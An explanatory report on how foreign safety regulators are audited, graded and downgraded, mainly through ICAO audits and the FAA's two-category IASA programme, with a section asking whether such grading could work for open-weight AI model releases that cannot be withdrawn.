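# How Foreign Safety Regulators Are Graded and Downgraded, and Whether Grading Could Work Before AI Model Releases

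## What it means to trust, grade and downgrade a foreign regulator

A safety regulator is a public body that decides which firms may fly passengers, make medicines or sell medical devices in its country, and keeps checking those firms afterwards. In aviation, this work is called safety oversight. It consists of the laws, trained inspectors, licensing, surveillance and enforcement that a state uses to make sure the firms it licenses meet its safety rules.

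Aircraft and medicines cross borders, but a regulator's powers mostly end there. A country could in principle inspect every foreign airline and factory that serves or supplies it, but hardly any country has the staff, so countries accept much of one another's work. A few schemes go further and grade the foreign regulator. If its oversight weakens, they downgrade it, which means formally lowering its grade, with stated consequences for the firms it oversees. Some AI models cannot be withdrawn once their developer has published them, and whether grading could also work for AI depends on that limitation.

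### Why countries accept foreign approvals

The Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty, set the rules for international flight and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now the United Nations agency that writes the minimum standards. According to ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2017), Article 33 of the treaty requires a member state to treat another member's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences as valid if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

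Read literally, the proviso covers only a country's requirements, so a country with a perfect rulebook and no inspectors would satisfy it. In 1992 ICAO's Assembly acknowledged that its standards depend on effective government oversight. In the same year the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formally established the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) programme, which grades foreign aviation regulators. ICAO began auditing its members in 1999.

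No treaty of that kind covers medicines worldwide, and regulators rely on each other's work for practical reasons. IMDRF (2026), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, points to products that grow more complex while regulators, firms and testing bodies run short of resources. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) makes a similar case. A regulator that uses assessments from abroad can assign its own staff to work that nobody else will do for it, such as watching for side effects among local patients or overseeing local factories. WHO's *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020), a draft of the same guidance, reports a survey in which the practice was especially common among well-resourced authorities.

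### Recognition and reliance

Recognition is one of two different ways to accept a foreign regulator's work. WHO defines it as accepting another regulator's decision, which makes a further assessment at home unnecessary. Mexico's medicines regulator, for example, accepts marketing authorisations (permissions to sell a medicine) from certain foreign authorities, whether or not those authorities accept Mexico's.

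Reliance is a weaker form of trust, in which the home regulator gives significant weight to a foreign assessment but makes its own decision and answers for it. Singapore does this for many medical devices. If Australia, Canada, Europe, Japan or the USA has authorised a device through certain routes, its maker can ask Singapore for a shortened evaluation. The maker usually sends proof of the foreign approval and a summary of the technical file, and the device must have exactly the same intended use as was approved abroad.

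Recognition usually requires binding law. Mutual recognition also requires each side to examine the other's system first and find it equivalent to its own. The European Union has mutual recognition agreements on inspections with Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the USA.

Anyone designing a downgrade should consider that a foreign regulator's mistake passes without a domestic check under recognition, while a domestic official has some chance of catching it under reliance. That chance is small if the shortened review only checks that two products match. WHO recommends that regulators go back to the original assessment, but accepts that some will rely on a decision that was itself based on reliance. One weak assessment can then affect countries that never chose to trust the regulator that made it.

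### Judging the regulator instead of the firm

The grade applies to the foreign authority. The FAA's public overview of the American scheme, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, states that the assessment covers a country's ability to meet international standards, not any particular airline.

Grading regulators rather than airlines can be unfair, because an excellent airline from a badly graded country cannot open a new route to the United States, while a mediocre one from a well graded country can apply to. But an inspection shows only an airline's condition that week, and a certificate is useful only if someone will still be checking the airline two years later, which only its own regulator is placed to do. The EU Air Safety List publicly names airlines that the EU bans or restricts in its airspace. For some countries it names every airline, which is in effect a judgement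 on the authority that certified them.

### The eight critical elements

ICAO divides a working oversight system into eight critical elements, and both its own audits and the FAA's assessments use them as the standard. The examples below are simple ways to fail the requirements in ICAO's manual for each element.

1. Primary aviation legislation, the basic aviation law. Failure: inspectors have no legal right to enter an airline's hangar or read its records.
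2. Specific operating regulations, the detailed rules under that law. Failure: ICAO amends a standard and the national rule stays as it was, because no official has the job of updating it.
3. State system and functions, meaning an authority with a clear mandate, staff and money. Failure: airlines pay so much better than the authority that its inspectors keep leaving.
4. Qualified technical personnel. Failure: a new inspector approves maintenance workshops before finishing on-the-job training.
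5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information. Failure: two inspectors examine the same airline against different checklists, since the authority has never written a handbook.
6. Licensing, certification, authorisation and approval. Failure: the authority gives an airline its certificate with serious findings still open and no agreed plan to fix them.
7. Surveillance, the checking that continues after approval. Failure: once the airline has its certificate, no inspector comes back.
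8. Resolution of safety issues. Failure: inspectors write up the same defect year after year, and no deadline or penalty follows.

ICAO now defines safety oversight as making sure that firms comply with national safety law. A state could meet that definition by fully enforcing weak rules. The second element prevents this by requiring the national rules to conform to the standards in the Convention's annexes.

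The manual groups the first five elements as establishing a system and the other three as implementing it. States find establishment easier. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers audits up to the end of 2024, gives average scores of about 78 per cent for primary legislation, 63 per cent for surveillance and 57 per cent for resolving safety issues. Passing a law is more or less a single act, while surveillance costs money every year and its results annoy the firms under inspection, which may include the state's own airline.

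### The choices in any grading scheme

A country that grades foreign regulators alone, as the United States does, can back its grades with access to its own market, but it also has trade and diplomatic interests in the result. An international body is less affected by such interests but depends more on the cooperation of the states it grades. ICAO, for example, had to postpone ten of its activities between 2022 and 2024 at the request of the states concerned. Regulators can also grade one another, as they do in the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of authorities that inspect medicine factories. WHO describes the scheme as informal and non-binding.

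Evidence about a regulator can come from documents, visits or its actual performance. Documents are easy to collect but tend to make the regulator look better than it is. ICAO checks a state's corrections remotely mainly when they concern laws, policies and written procedures, and it leaves questions that require an on-site check for its visits. WHO uses both a standard benchmarking tool and a separate performance evaluation before it names a medicines regulator a WHO-Listed Authority, which means others can rely on its work for stated products and functions.

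The FAA and ICAO use different scales. The FAA puts countries that meet ICAO's oversight standards in Category 1 and those that do not in Category 2, and failing one critical element is enough for Category 2. ICAO gives each state a percentage, the share of applicable audit questions that it answers satisfactorily, and separately issues a "significant safety concern" for a gap that puts international flights at immediate risk. A percentage can show a slow decline that would not show up on a two-grade scale until the country was downgraded. But an average also lets good legislation make up for missing inspections, even though legislation does little to protect passengers on an aircraft that nobody has checked. The FAA's stricter rule seems better on this point, at least where the grade decides who may fly.

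Trust in a foreign regulator may expire unless renewed, or last until withdrawn. The FAA states no expiry date for Category 1. It may revisit a country and can reassess it whenever it has reason to believe that standards have slipped, so the FAA is responsible for noticing a decline. A country can therefore keep a grade that no longer reflects its standards. In 2013 the FAA announced a procedure for removing countries from its published list when their airlines no longer serve the United States, alone or through a partnership with an American carrier, and their authorities have been out of contact for a long time.

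WHO's older label for trusted medicines regulators, "stringent regulatory authority", was a more extreme case. It applied to authorities that, before 23 October 2015, were members of an international standards body or had certain connections with its members, so a regulator that lost half its inspectors in 2016 would have kept the label.

Finally, a lower grade has little effect unless it restricts something. Category 2 prevents a country's airlines from starting new services to the United States or new code-shares (arrangements in which one airline sells seats on another's flights). Existing services may continue at their level at the time of the assessment. An ICAO score does not close any routes by itself, though other states can act on it.

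| Scheme | Who grades | Main evidence | Grades | How long trust lasts | What a lower grade stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA (IASA) | One importing country | Visit to the authority, other reliable information | Category 1 or 2 | Until withdrawn | New services and code-shares; existing ones stay at current levels |
| ICAO audits | UN agency | Answers to standard questions, with proof | Percentage, plus significant safety concerns | Until ICAO changes an answer | Nothing directly |
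| EU Air Safety List | A bloc of importing countries | Audit findings, inspections of aircraft | Banned, restricted or not on the list | Until the EU amends the list | Flights in EU airspace, wholly or in part |
| WHO-Listed Authorities | UN agency | Benchmarking and performance evaluation | Listed or not, by product and function | Until the next scheduled renewal | Other regulators' grounds for relying on it |
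| PIC/S | Fellow regulators | Peer assessment of factory inspections | Member or not | Subject to periodic reassessment | Nothing automatically |

The right-hand column varies more than one might expect, given how similar the schemes' aims are. Only the American and European schemes close a market. The other three inform decisions made by other countries, so a downgrade has only as much force as those countries choose to give it.

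### Releases that nobody can undo

An AI model stores what it has learned in training as a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, so they can switch the model off if a regulator orders them to stop. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can copy, run and modify the model. This is the clearest case of an irreversible release, which no later decision can undo because copies are outside the developer's control.

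Aviation and medicines do not have this problem in the same form. An airline needs continuing permission to fly to another country. According to the FAA's overview, the usual American air transport agreement lets either side suspend that permission, immediately if safety demands it. A drug factory has to make and ship each new batch. A downgrade cannot undo harm already done, but it can stop future flights and deliveries, because further exposure depends on something the regulated firm has yet to do.

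Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without the developer's help. Governments could still order websites to take the files down or forbid companies to use the model, and the developer could release a safer version. But these measures only work on people who comply, and someone who wants the model for an attack will keep the old copy, which will run as well as before.

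Suppose a country accepts another's approvals of open-weight models and later downgrades the regulator that gave them. The natural precedent to follow would be the FAA's Category 2 rating, which blocks new services and leaves existing ones alone. The FAA can tighten that compromise later, but a downgrade for open-weight models could only stop new approvals from counting, because models already released would remain available.

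A downgrade would therefore have to come before the bad approval, so the grader must notice early that a regulator is weakening. ICAO carried out almost 100 activities of all kinds in the three years to the end of 2024, roughly one for every two member states. At that pace, an AI regulator could lose its best evaluators in the spring and approve an open-weight model in the summer, and the grader might not visit until the following year.

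## Measuring whether a regulator still does its job: ICAO audits

A country that wants to know whether a foreign aviation regulator is weakening can start with the results of ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), because ICAO has used the same method on almost every state and publishes the scores online. By January 2025 it had audited 187 of its 193 member states, and it says those 187 account for 99 per cent of international air traffic. It had never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen. Its audits of Afghanistan and Iraq covered documents only.

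### From periodic audits to continuous monitoring

The first audits, in 1999, covered the licensing of pilots and other personnel, aircraft operations and airworthiness (whether aircraft are fit to fly). ICAO added accident investigation, air navigation services and airports in 2005. An audit shows how a regulator works at the time of the visit, and becomes less accurate as inspectors leave and airlines grow. In 2010 ICAO's Assembly decided to adopt a "continuous monitoring approach", which started in January 2013 after a two-year transition.

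ICAO still sends auditors under this approach. Between visits it also collects information from the states themselves and from partners such as the United States and the European Commission. Each year it decides which states to audit next, taking into account earlier results, air traffic and progress on known problems.

ICAO's monitoring is "continuous" more in how it collects information than in how it audits. According to an ICAO working paper for its Assembly (ICAO, 2025), only 36 of the almost 100 activities in 2022–2024 were full audits, and 14 were workshops. At twelve full audits a year, ICAO would need more than 15 years to audit 187 states, though in practice it visits some much sooner and others much later. In 2025, ICAO carried out 20 activities of all kinds, and there were seven postponements, according to the programme's newsletter, *USOAP Insight* (2026).

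One cause is a shortage of auditors. ICAO's own staff cannot meet the demand, so it borrows experts from national authorities, and at the end of 2024 it had 114 qualified auditors on its list. Postponements make this worse, because when a state asks late to postpone its audit, ICAO often has too little time to prepare an audit of another country. An expert group recommended that ICAO respond to such requests by demanding information from the state and, if appropriate, by raising a significant safety concern, its most serious finding. ICAO has revised its audit manual in response.

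### What the state does and what the auditors do

A state first assesses itself. ICAO gives it a standard set of "protocol questions", each checking one requirement from the Chicago Convention, ICAO's standards or its guidance. Officials mark every question as satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, explain the answer and attach evidence, according to ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024). They can use the same tool to run internal audits. But a state cannot raise its own score this way, because ICAO must verify the evidence before it closes a finding.

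ICAO used 790 questions until the middle of 2025. Its 2024 edition, which according to ICAO's *Update on USOAP CMA SSP Protocol Questions* (2026) applies to all activities that started after 1 July 2025, has 851. ICAO's *USOAP Update* (2025) breaks most of them down by subject:

| Subject | Questions in the 2024 edition |
|---|---|
| Airworthiness of aircraft | 198 |
| Airports and ground aids | 153 |
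| Aircraft operations | 136 |
| Air navigation services | 128 |
| Personnel licensing and training | 100 |
| Accident investigation | 84 |
| Legislation and regulations | 23 |
| Organisation of the authority | 13 |

The other 16 questions presumably cover state safety programmes, which ICAO made a separate subject in this edition. Every question also belongs to one of the eight critical elements, so ICAO can score a state by subject or by element.

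The auditors then visit the state. ICAO sets the length of the audit and the size of the team according to the complexity of the state's aviation. The state has to show that it complies. If the auditors cannot obtain enough evidence, ICAO issues a finding, marks the question "not satisfactory" and lowers the score. Six of the audits in 2022–2024 covered only priority questions, the ones that most affect flight safety.

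Finally, ICAO checks whether the state has corrected its failures. When it cannot do this remotely, it sends a team there on an ICAO Coordinated Validation Mission. These missions can raise a state's score substantially. Nigeria's rose from 70.12 per cent in its 2023 audit to 91.45 per cent after a mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026), a trade report.

Validation favors higher scores, however, because the team rechecks what the state failed and has no general duty to recheck what it passed. Between full audits, a score therefore tends to rise or stay the same, even if the authority has stopped doing something that auditors approved years earlier. Nigeria's new score is good evidence that it has fixed many of its old problems, but weaker evidence that nothing else has got worse since 2023.

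### Calculating the score

ICAO calls a state's percentage its effective implementation score:

score = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

Suppose ICAO has 200 questions and leaves out 20 that don't apply to a state because it has no aircraft manufacturers. The state satisfies 120 of the remaining 180, so it scores 66.7 per cent. It then rewrites its regulations and handbooks, and ICAO accepts corrections on 18 questions.

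| | Applicable questions | Satisfactory at the audit | Satisfactory after the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements 1–5 (establishing the system) | 120 | 90 (75%) | 108 (90%) |
| Elements 6–8 (using the system) | 60 | 30 (50%) | 30 (50%) |
| Whole state | 180 | 120 (66.7%) | 138 (76.7%) |

The score has risen by ten points without any more airline inspections. ICAO partly addresses this by publishing separate scores for elements 6 to 8 and for the priority questions. It warns that a state with a low score on the priority questions may be at higher risk of a significant safety concern. Anyone who relies on a foreign regulator should check these two scores before the overall one.

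The formula also gives every question the same weight, so subjects with more questions affect the total more. Airworthiness accounts for almost a quarter of the 2024 questions, although some of these will not apply to a state that builds no aircraft. The authority's organisation, including its funding and staff, accounts for less than 2 per cent. Other subjects do include questions about their own inspectors, but an authority could lose its budget and its total might change only slightly at first.

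### The world average and the targets

In a July 2026 press release, ICAO put the world average for 2025 at 69 per cent and reported that more states were meeting its target level of oversight. It had published two averages for the end of 2024, 67.71 per cent in the Assembly paper and 68.67 per cent in its report on the 2022–2024 audits. One passage of that report ties the higher figure to the 159 states that had taken part in continuous monitoring, which may explain the gap. Because two figures for the same date differ by about one point, a one-point change in the world average from one publication to the next probably means very little.

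At the end of 2024, 133 of the 187 states ICAO had audited scored 60 per cent or more. The *Global Aviation Safety Plan* for 2026–2028 (ICAO, 2025) has the overall aim of no deaths in commercial operations by 2030 and beyond, and includes targets for states to improve their oversight.

Regional averages vary widely. AFRAA's *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026), a presentation from the African Airlines Association, gives Africa an average of 62.2 per cent in 2025. The continent scored 76.7 per cent for primary legislation but only 48 per cent for surveillance and 37.7 per cent for resolving safety issues.

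ICAO argues that states tend to improve with each new audit, but its recent results do not support this. Over the ten years to 2024, it compared the latest result with the previous one in 89 cases. Scores rose in 50 of them, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34, for an overall average gain of almost five points. But in 2022–2024 alone, according to the Assembly paper, 25 scores rose by an average of 11.16 points and 17 fell by an average of 16.98, an overall average loss of about 0.2 points per audit.

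The size of the falls matters more for a grading scheme than the average. In 21 of the 89 cases, nearly one in four, the state lost 15 points or more. A country that relies on an old score to accept a foreign regulator's approvals risks missing a drop that large.

### Significant safety concerns

ICAO raises a significant safety concern when a state lets a firm keep using an approval even though it does not meet the minimum requirements set by the state and by ICAO's standards, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. An example would be an authority that lets an airline keep flying abroad on a certificate it does not qualify for.

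ICAO can raise a concern during an audit or a validation mission, or after a mandatory information request, which is a formal demand for documents. If the state misses the deadline or answers incompletely, ICAO can issue a finding or raise a concern if there are grounds for one. This gives ICAO some power over states it has no immediate plan to visit. It sent these requests to four states in 2022–2024, and all four gave satisfactory answers.

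When ICAO confirms a concern, it sends the full technical details to the state's authority and to all other member states, which can then decide whether to restrict that state's airlines. The public sees a red flag against the country in the online results. ICAO's public guidance gives no fixed deadline for fixing the problem, but the state undertakes to report regularly on its progress. To clear the concern, the state has to show ICAO that its corrections work, normally during a validation mission.

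Resolving a concern can take a long time. ICAO raised eleven concerns in 2022–2024, and eight of them were still open at the end of 2024, along with a ninth that had been open since 2018. The nine affected Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. AFRAA counted three African states with open concerns in 2025, the same number as on ICAO's list a year earlier.

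ICAO also tells the public that a concern does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency, and does not by itself mean that flying with an airline from that state is unsafe. This is compatible with the words "immediate risk" because ICAO does not inspect airlines. A concern means it has found that nobody is reliably stopping unsafe airlines from operating, but a good airline in the same country may be as safe as before. Other regulators still have a reason to act, because they can no longer use the state's certificates to tell safe airlines from unsafe ones.

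### Costa Rica: 89.7 per cent, then 61.9

Costa Rica is a good test of how long an audit result stays useful. According to the newspaper La Nación, ICAO gave the country 89.7 per cent in 2017, far above the world average. In 2019 the FAA moved it to Category 2. Costa Rica regained Category 1 in early 2021. ICAO audited it again in October and November 2025 and lowered its score to 61.9 per cent.

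| Period | Latest ICAO score | FAA category |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to the 2019 downgrade | 89.7% | 1 |
| 2019 to early 2021 | 89.7% | 2 |
| Early 2021 to the new ICAO result | 89.7% | 1 |
| After the new ICAO result | 61.9% | 1 |

In 2019 ICAO's score placed the authority among the better regulators in the world, while the FAA judged that it did not meet ICAO's own standards. The disagreement had reversed after the 2025 audit, when ICAO's score was below the world average but the FAA still had the authority in its higher category.

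The FAA and ICAO disagree partly because they turn failures into grades differently. A country that scores 89.7 per cent still has unsatisfactory answers to about one question in ten. If many of those failures are in a single element, the FAA can put the country in Category 2 while ICAO's average barely changes. Both graders could therefore have been right in 2019. Oversight may also have worsened between 2017 and 2019, or ICAO may have been too generous in 2017. The scores alone are not enough to tell which of these happened.

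The FAA concentrates on personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, whereas ICAO also scores airports, air navigation and accident investigation. This difference in scope does not fully explain why their results for Costa Rica differed, because the country's ICAO score for personnel licensing, a subject central to the FAA's assessments, fell from 91.3 to 39.24 per cent.

ICAO also changed its audit questions. In air navigation alone, it revised 108 of the 122 questions in its 2020 edition, deleted five, added eleven and left nine unchanged. Costa Rica's 2017 audit used an even older set, so some of the fall in its score may reflect different questions, but this is unlikely to explain most of it. The authority's score for organisation fell from 100 to 54.5 per cent, and ICAO kept the number of questions on that subject at 13 in the latest revision. With so few questions, 54.5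 per cent must mean that six of the eleven applicable questions had satisfactory answers. New questions about airlines' safety management systems could not have lowered the result either, because ICAO added them to its audits only in August 2026.

When the preliminary figures became known in November 2025, the transport minister, Efraím Zeledón, and the civil aviation authority rejected them because the audit was not yet final. Zeledón argued that the 2017 score remained in force until then. Preliminary results can change, but his argument implied that an eight-year-old score still described the authority accurately, which is difficult to defend after a Category 2 rating in between. When ICAO later published a score of 61.9 per cent, his office said he could not comment because neither he nor the country's aviation council had received the information.

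La Nación seems to have been mistaken in comparing the new score with a target of 75 per cent. The newspaper took that figure from a document that ICAO lists as its Global Aviation *Security* Plan, which deals with threats such as attacks on aircraft and has a separate audit programme.

Costa Rica was not unusual in having an old score on display, because ICAO's public viewer, *Safety Audit Results*, shows the score from each state's latest activity, however old. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over ICAO's monitoring work in 2026, sees a "clear need" to explore time limits for audit results, although ICAO has made no decision. A group of experts will also review the programme between September 2026 and May 2027. An expiry date would have prevented anyone from treating Costa Rica's 2017 score as current in 2025, though it would not have revealed what happened there.

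### Do low scores go with more accidents?

ICAO's main evidence that its audits improve safety is a comparison of actual and estimated fatal accidents. It plotted the number of fatal accidents in each year from 1975 to 2024, then estimated how many there would have been as traffic grew if the fatal accident rate had never fallen below its 1975–1999 low. The actual number fell while the estimate rose.

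ICAO made the comparison stricter by using the best rate of the earlier period instead of the average. But the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the audits. Aircraft, warning equipment and pilot training improved in the same years, and ICAO itself credits better technology and other safety measures along with the programme. ICAO also started the audits after a rise in accidents during the late 1980s and 1990s, so some improvement might have followed anyway.

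More importantly, the comparison covers the world as a whole, so it cannot show whether countries with low scores have more accidents. That would require comparing each state's score at the time of its audit with its airlines' accidents per flight in the following years. Even then, a link between scores and accidents could come from wealth, since rich countries can afford both more inspectors and newer aircraft. An accident might also prompt a closer audit and so cause the low score.

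Fatal accidents are also so rare that a country's record over a few years is a poor measure of its safety. In 2025 airlines made about 38 million flights and had 85 accidents, four of them fatal, which is 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures. A country whose airlines make 100,000 flights a year at that rate would expect one fatal accident in about 90 years. If its airlines were ten times as dangerous, it would expect one in about nine years, and would still have about a 58 per cent chance of getting through any five-year period without one. Death counts are even less steady. They rose from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025, although fatal accidents fell from ten to four, because a single accident killed 260 people.

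Because accidents are rare, a clean accident record is very weak evidence that a small country's oversight is good, which is the best reason for auditing the oversight directly. But the same rarity makes it hard to prove that the audit score measures the right thing. ICAO's figures do not establish that a state at 60 per cent is more dangerous to fly with than one at 80. The safest reading of a low score is that the state could not show it carries out many of the checks ICAO considers necessary. That is enough reason for a grader to look more closely, but probably not to close a market without further evidence.

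### Do the audits only measure paperwork?

ICAO's audits can be criticised for testing a state's documents more than the safety of its airlines, and ICAO has found some support for this in its own audits. In air navigation, authorities often write their inspectors' guidance to mirror the audit questions. This helps with the next audit but leaves unclear what an inspector should verify at a control centre and how.

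The trend in the scores also fits the criticism. Between 2014 and 2024, the average score for the five elements that cover setting up an oversight system rose by 9.6 points. The average for the three elements that cover using the system rose by only 3.7 points, and the score for one of them, resolving safety issues, rose by two.

Yet the same scores show that auditors do not simply accept documents. In ICAO's West and Central African region, the 2024 average was 82.6 per cent for primary legislation but 35.7 per cent for resolving safety issues. If good paperwork were enough, states with good laws would score well in both areas. To prepare its auditors for the new questions on safety management, ICAO has also trained them to distinguish a process that exists only on paper from one that an authority really uses.

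The criticism is therefore strong against the overall percentage and weaker against the scores for single elements.

### Which elements show a decline early

Judging from how an authority works, the first signs of decline should appear in staffing, which belongs to the third and fourth elements (the authority's resources and the qualifications of its personnel). ICAO has not tested this order against past cases. An authority that pays badly loses experienced inspectors months or years before anyone can see the effect on an aircraft. ICAO found that 45 per cent of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff, and that 35 per cent have no effective way to ensure enough money for oversight. More than 55 per cent have not fully carried out the training plans for their aircraft operations inspectors.

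Surveillance and the resolution of safety issues, the seventh and eighth elements, should weaken next. With fewer inspectors, the authority postpones inspections and then leaves known problems open past their deadlines, and both can be counted. In aircraft operations, 45 per cent of states lack a complete programme for checking that certified airlines still comply. About 40 per cent have no working procedure for imposing increasingly severe penalties, from fines to suspensions, on an airline that does not correct its faults in time.

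Licensing and certification, the sixth element, is a later sign of decline. An authority can keep issuing certificates at its normal speed after losing the staff who checked applications, so the number of approvals may look normal after their quality has dropped. A significant safety concern comes later still, because by definition it means a firm is already using an approval without meeting the requirements.

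Primary legislation, operating regulations and written guidance (the first, second and fifth elements) are the least useful for warning that a regulator is no longer doing its job. A law stays in force even if the regulator loses its inspectors. Regulations become outdated when ICAO amends its standards, but that takes years to show.

Early signs help only if somebody reports them between audits. An authority's own records include monthly figures on staff numbers, missed inspections and overdue findings, and a grader could request these without sending anyone abroad. But the authority has a strong incentive to make the figures look better, for example by counting trainees as inspectors. The grader would need to compare them with evidence the authority does not control, such as foreign inspectors' checks on the country's aircraft when they land elsewhere.

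## Moving a regulator to a lower category: the FAA procedure

The FAA follows a set procedure when it acts on evidence that a foreign regulator is weakening, and the country either keeps Category 1 or drops to Category 2. The agency began designing the procedure after a foreign airline had a major accident in New York in 1990, according to its internal order *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016). It visited 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States, then made the programme permanent because of what it found.

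### What starts an assessment

The FAA assesses a country for the first time after one of its airlines applies to the US Department of Transportation to fly to the United States with its own aircraft or to carry a US airline's code. Kazakhstan reached this stage in 2026 because Air Astana wants to fly to the United States, according to Qazinform's *FAA completes five-day aviation safety assessment in Kazakhstan* (2026). The FAA waits for an application because many countries used to ask for an assessment before they had an airline, or before their airline had an aircraft that could make the trip.

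Reassessments of countries that already have Category 1 are harder to schedule. The FAA promised in *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2000) to review every grade at least once every two years, and sooner if new information raised doubts. A review does not have to include a visit, and the FAA's last two visits to India were five years apart.

The FAA explained how it chooses countries for reassessment in a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022). Its staff analyse the risk of every country on the list at least once a year, and again when they receive new safety information. They consider:

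- how much service the country's airlines have, or want, to the United States;
- the authority's governance, including whether it contracts out its oversight work or leaves known safety problems unresolved;
- the time since the last assessment;
- ICAO's audit results, which the FAA considers less useful once they are more than two years old;
- the FAA's own information, such as inspections of the country's aircraft on the ground, complaints and questions from Congress.

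A foreign authority cannot easily improve some of the evidence in the last item just for an assessment, because American inspectors see the aircraft themselves. But the FAA published no weights or threshold, so outsiders cannot check why it picked one country before another.

Critics already thought in the 1990s that the FAA was gentler with larger trading partners such as China and Russia. Jane Levere reported in *Airline Business* magazine in early 1996 that more than half of the first 50 countries graded were in the Caribbean or Latin America. Tony Broderick, who ran the programme, denied any favouritism and said the FAA could not visit 80 countries at once.

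### The week on site

Before the visit, the FAA asks the authority to fill in the checklist that the team will use. Filling it in is voluntary, and anyone can download the forms from the FAA's *IASA Assessment Checklists*. The checklist has nine sections, one on general information and the complexity of the country's airlines and one for each of the eight critical elements (FAA, 2022). If the authority has answered in advance, the team can spend its time verifying the answers.

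The visit usually takes a week. Under the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013), the policy now in force, the team has a leader and specialists in operations, maintenance and aviation law. Each specialist works through the checklist with local officials. The team examines a sample of records and asks further questions where it finds gaps. It normally also visits an airline, as it did on the fourth day in Kazakhstan, but only to see how the airline and the authority deal with each other.

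A week of sampling can miss problems, and the authority knows the date in advance. Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight* reports that, before the FAA's November 2026 visit to India, the Indian regulator had carried out two rounds of airline inspections and planned a third. Those inspections may have made flying safer, but they also added recent activity to the files the FAA team would sample, so the team would learn more from records from a year or two earlier.

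The FAA can use other reliable sources in addition to its own assessment or in place of it. If ICAO had already documented the failure, for example, the FAA would not have to send a team before lowering the country's category.

### From findings to a published grade

The stages below are established practice. The 15-day and 90-day periods come from the proposal that the FAA published in August 2024.

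1. Oral briefing. Before the assessment ends, the team tells the authority what it has found. In Kazakhstan it did this on the fifth and last day.
2. Written findings. The FAA then sends a written record. Mexico's authority, which the team visited on 10–14 August 2026, expected its report within 60 days, according to Crónica's *AFAC informa que concluyó la evaluación IASA* (2026).
3. Final discussion. The two sides meet no earlier than 15 calendar days after the FAA delivers the written findings. The FAA has to begin these talks within 90 days of notifying the authority of a failure. Together they mark each finding as open or closed and sign a record of the discussion.
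4. Formal determination. If the authority still has not corrected its failures, the US government formally notifies the country that it is in Category 2.
5. Publication. The FAA updates its public list and issues a release whenever a country changes category.

The grade therefore depends on which failures remain at the end, so a regulator that failed during the visit can keep Category 1 if it corrects them in time. This gives it a strong incentive to act quickly. But while a regulator can rewrite a manual in a few weeks, hiring and training inspectors takes far longer, so the FAA has to judge whether a staffing plan is good enough to close a finding.

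The FAA found 21 problems among the 339 checklist items it reviewed in Mexico, according to Cuarto Poder's *Mantiene México categoría 1 en seguridad aérea*. It planned to return in December to check the corrections and give its result in February 2027, six months after its first visit. The previous assessment of India took much longer, about 18 months from the team's visit in October 2021 to the FAA's announcement in April 2023 that India would keep Category 1, according to ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026).

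If ICAO's formula applied to Mexico's checklist, and each of the 21 problems counted as an unsatisfactory answer, Mexico would score about 94 per cent. But failing one critical element is enough for Category 2, so Mexico could still lose Category 1 over one uncorrected problem.

### What Category 2 stops and what it allows

An airline needs two permissions to fly its own aircraft to the United States. The Department of Transportation grants economic authority, which is the commercial right to serve the market, and the FAA issues operations specifications, which set the conditions for flying there. Under a Category 2 rating, the Department's *Clarification Concerning Examination of Foreign Air Carriers’ Request for Expanded Economic Authority* (1995) allows the airline to renew its existing economic authority but not to obtain more. The FAA then writes the exact limits into the airline's operations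 specifications, using a template in its *OpSpec A008, IASA Category 2 Operational Restrictions, Operational Control, Aeronautical Weather* (2025).

| Activity | Under Category 2 |
|---|---|
| Scheduled flights already running | Continue on the listed routes at the listed frequency, under closer FAA inspection |
| New routes or more frequent flights | Not allowed |
| Charter flights | Limited to a stated number of flights |
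| Adding or substituting aircraft | Not allowed, except for a matching aircraft with written FAA approval, typically during maintenance |
| New special authorisations, such as for landing in poor visibility | Not allowed if they need the home authority's approval |
| US airline codes on the country's flights | Not allowed |
| Flights with aircraft and crew leased from a US or Category 1 airline | Allowed, including new services |

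The leasing exception follows from the purpose of the grade, because when an airline hires an aircraft together with its crew (a wet lease), a regulator that the FAA trusts still oversees the aircraft. The exception lets the airline keep growing, though it has to pay for the lease.

The ban on substituting aircraft can be costly. After Jamaica's downgrade, Air Jamaica could not use four leased Airbus A310s to serve the United States, or its own Boeing 727 on a new route to Newark. The airline was losing $3 million a month, according to Levere.

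The code-share rule is stricter than the rule on flights because it also covers existing arrangements. Crónica's *México, bajo la lupa de EU con nueva evaluación de seguridad aérea* (2026) explains that Mexican airlines had to wait until their country regained Category 1 to restore their code-shares. A passenger who buys a ticket from a US airline probably assumes that American standards apply to the whole journey, which is a good reason not to exempt existing code-shares.

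The same rating can have almost no immediate effect. When the FAA put Pakistan in Category 2 in July 2020, no airline had regular scheduled flights between Pakistan and the United States, according to eTurboNews' *FAA lowers international aviation safety rating for Pakistan*.

### Why existing flights continue

The policy of letting existing flights continue dates from the start of public grading, in the FAA's *Public Disclosure of the Results of Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Assessments* (1994). The middle grade then meant that the FAA was negotiating corrections with the authority, and it allowed flights during the talks but inspected them more closely.

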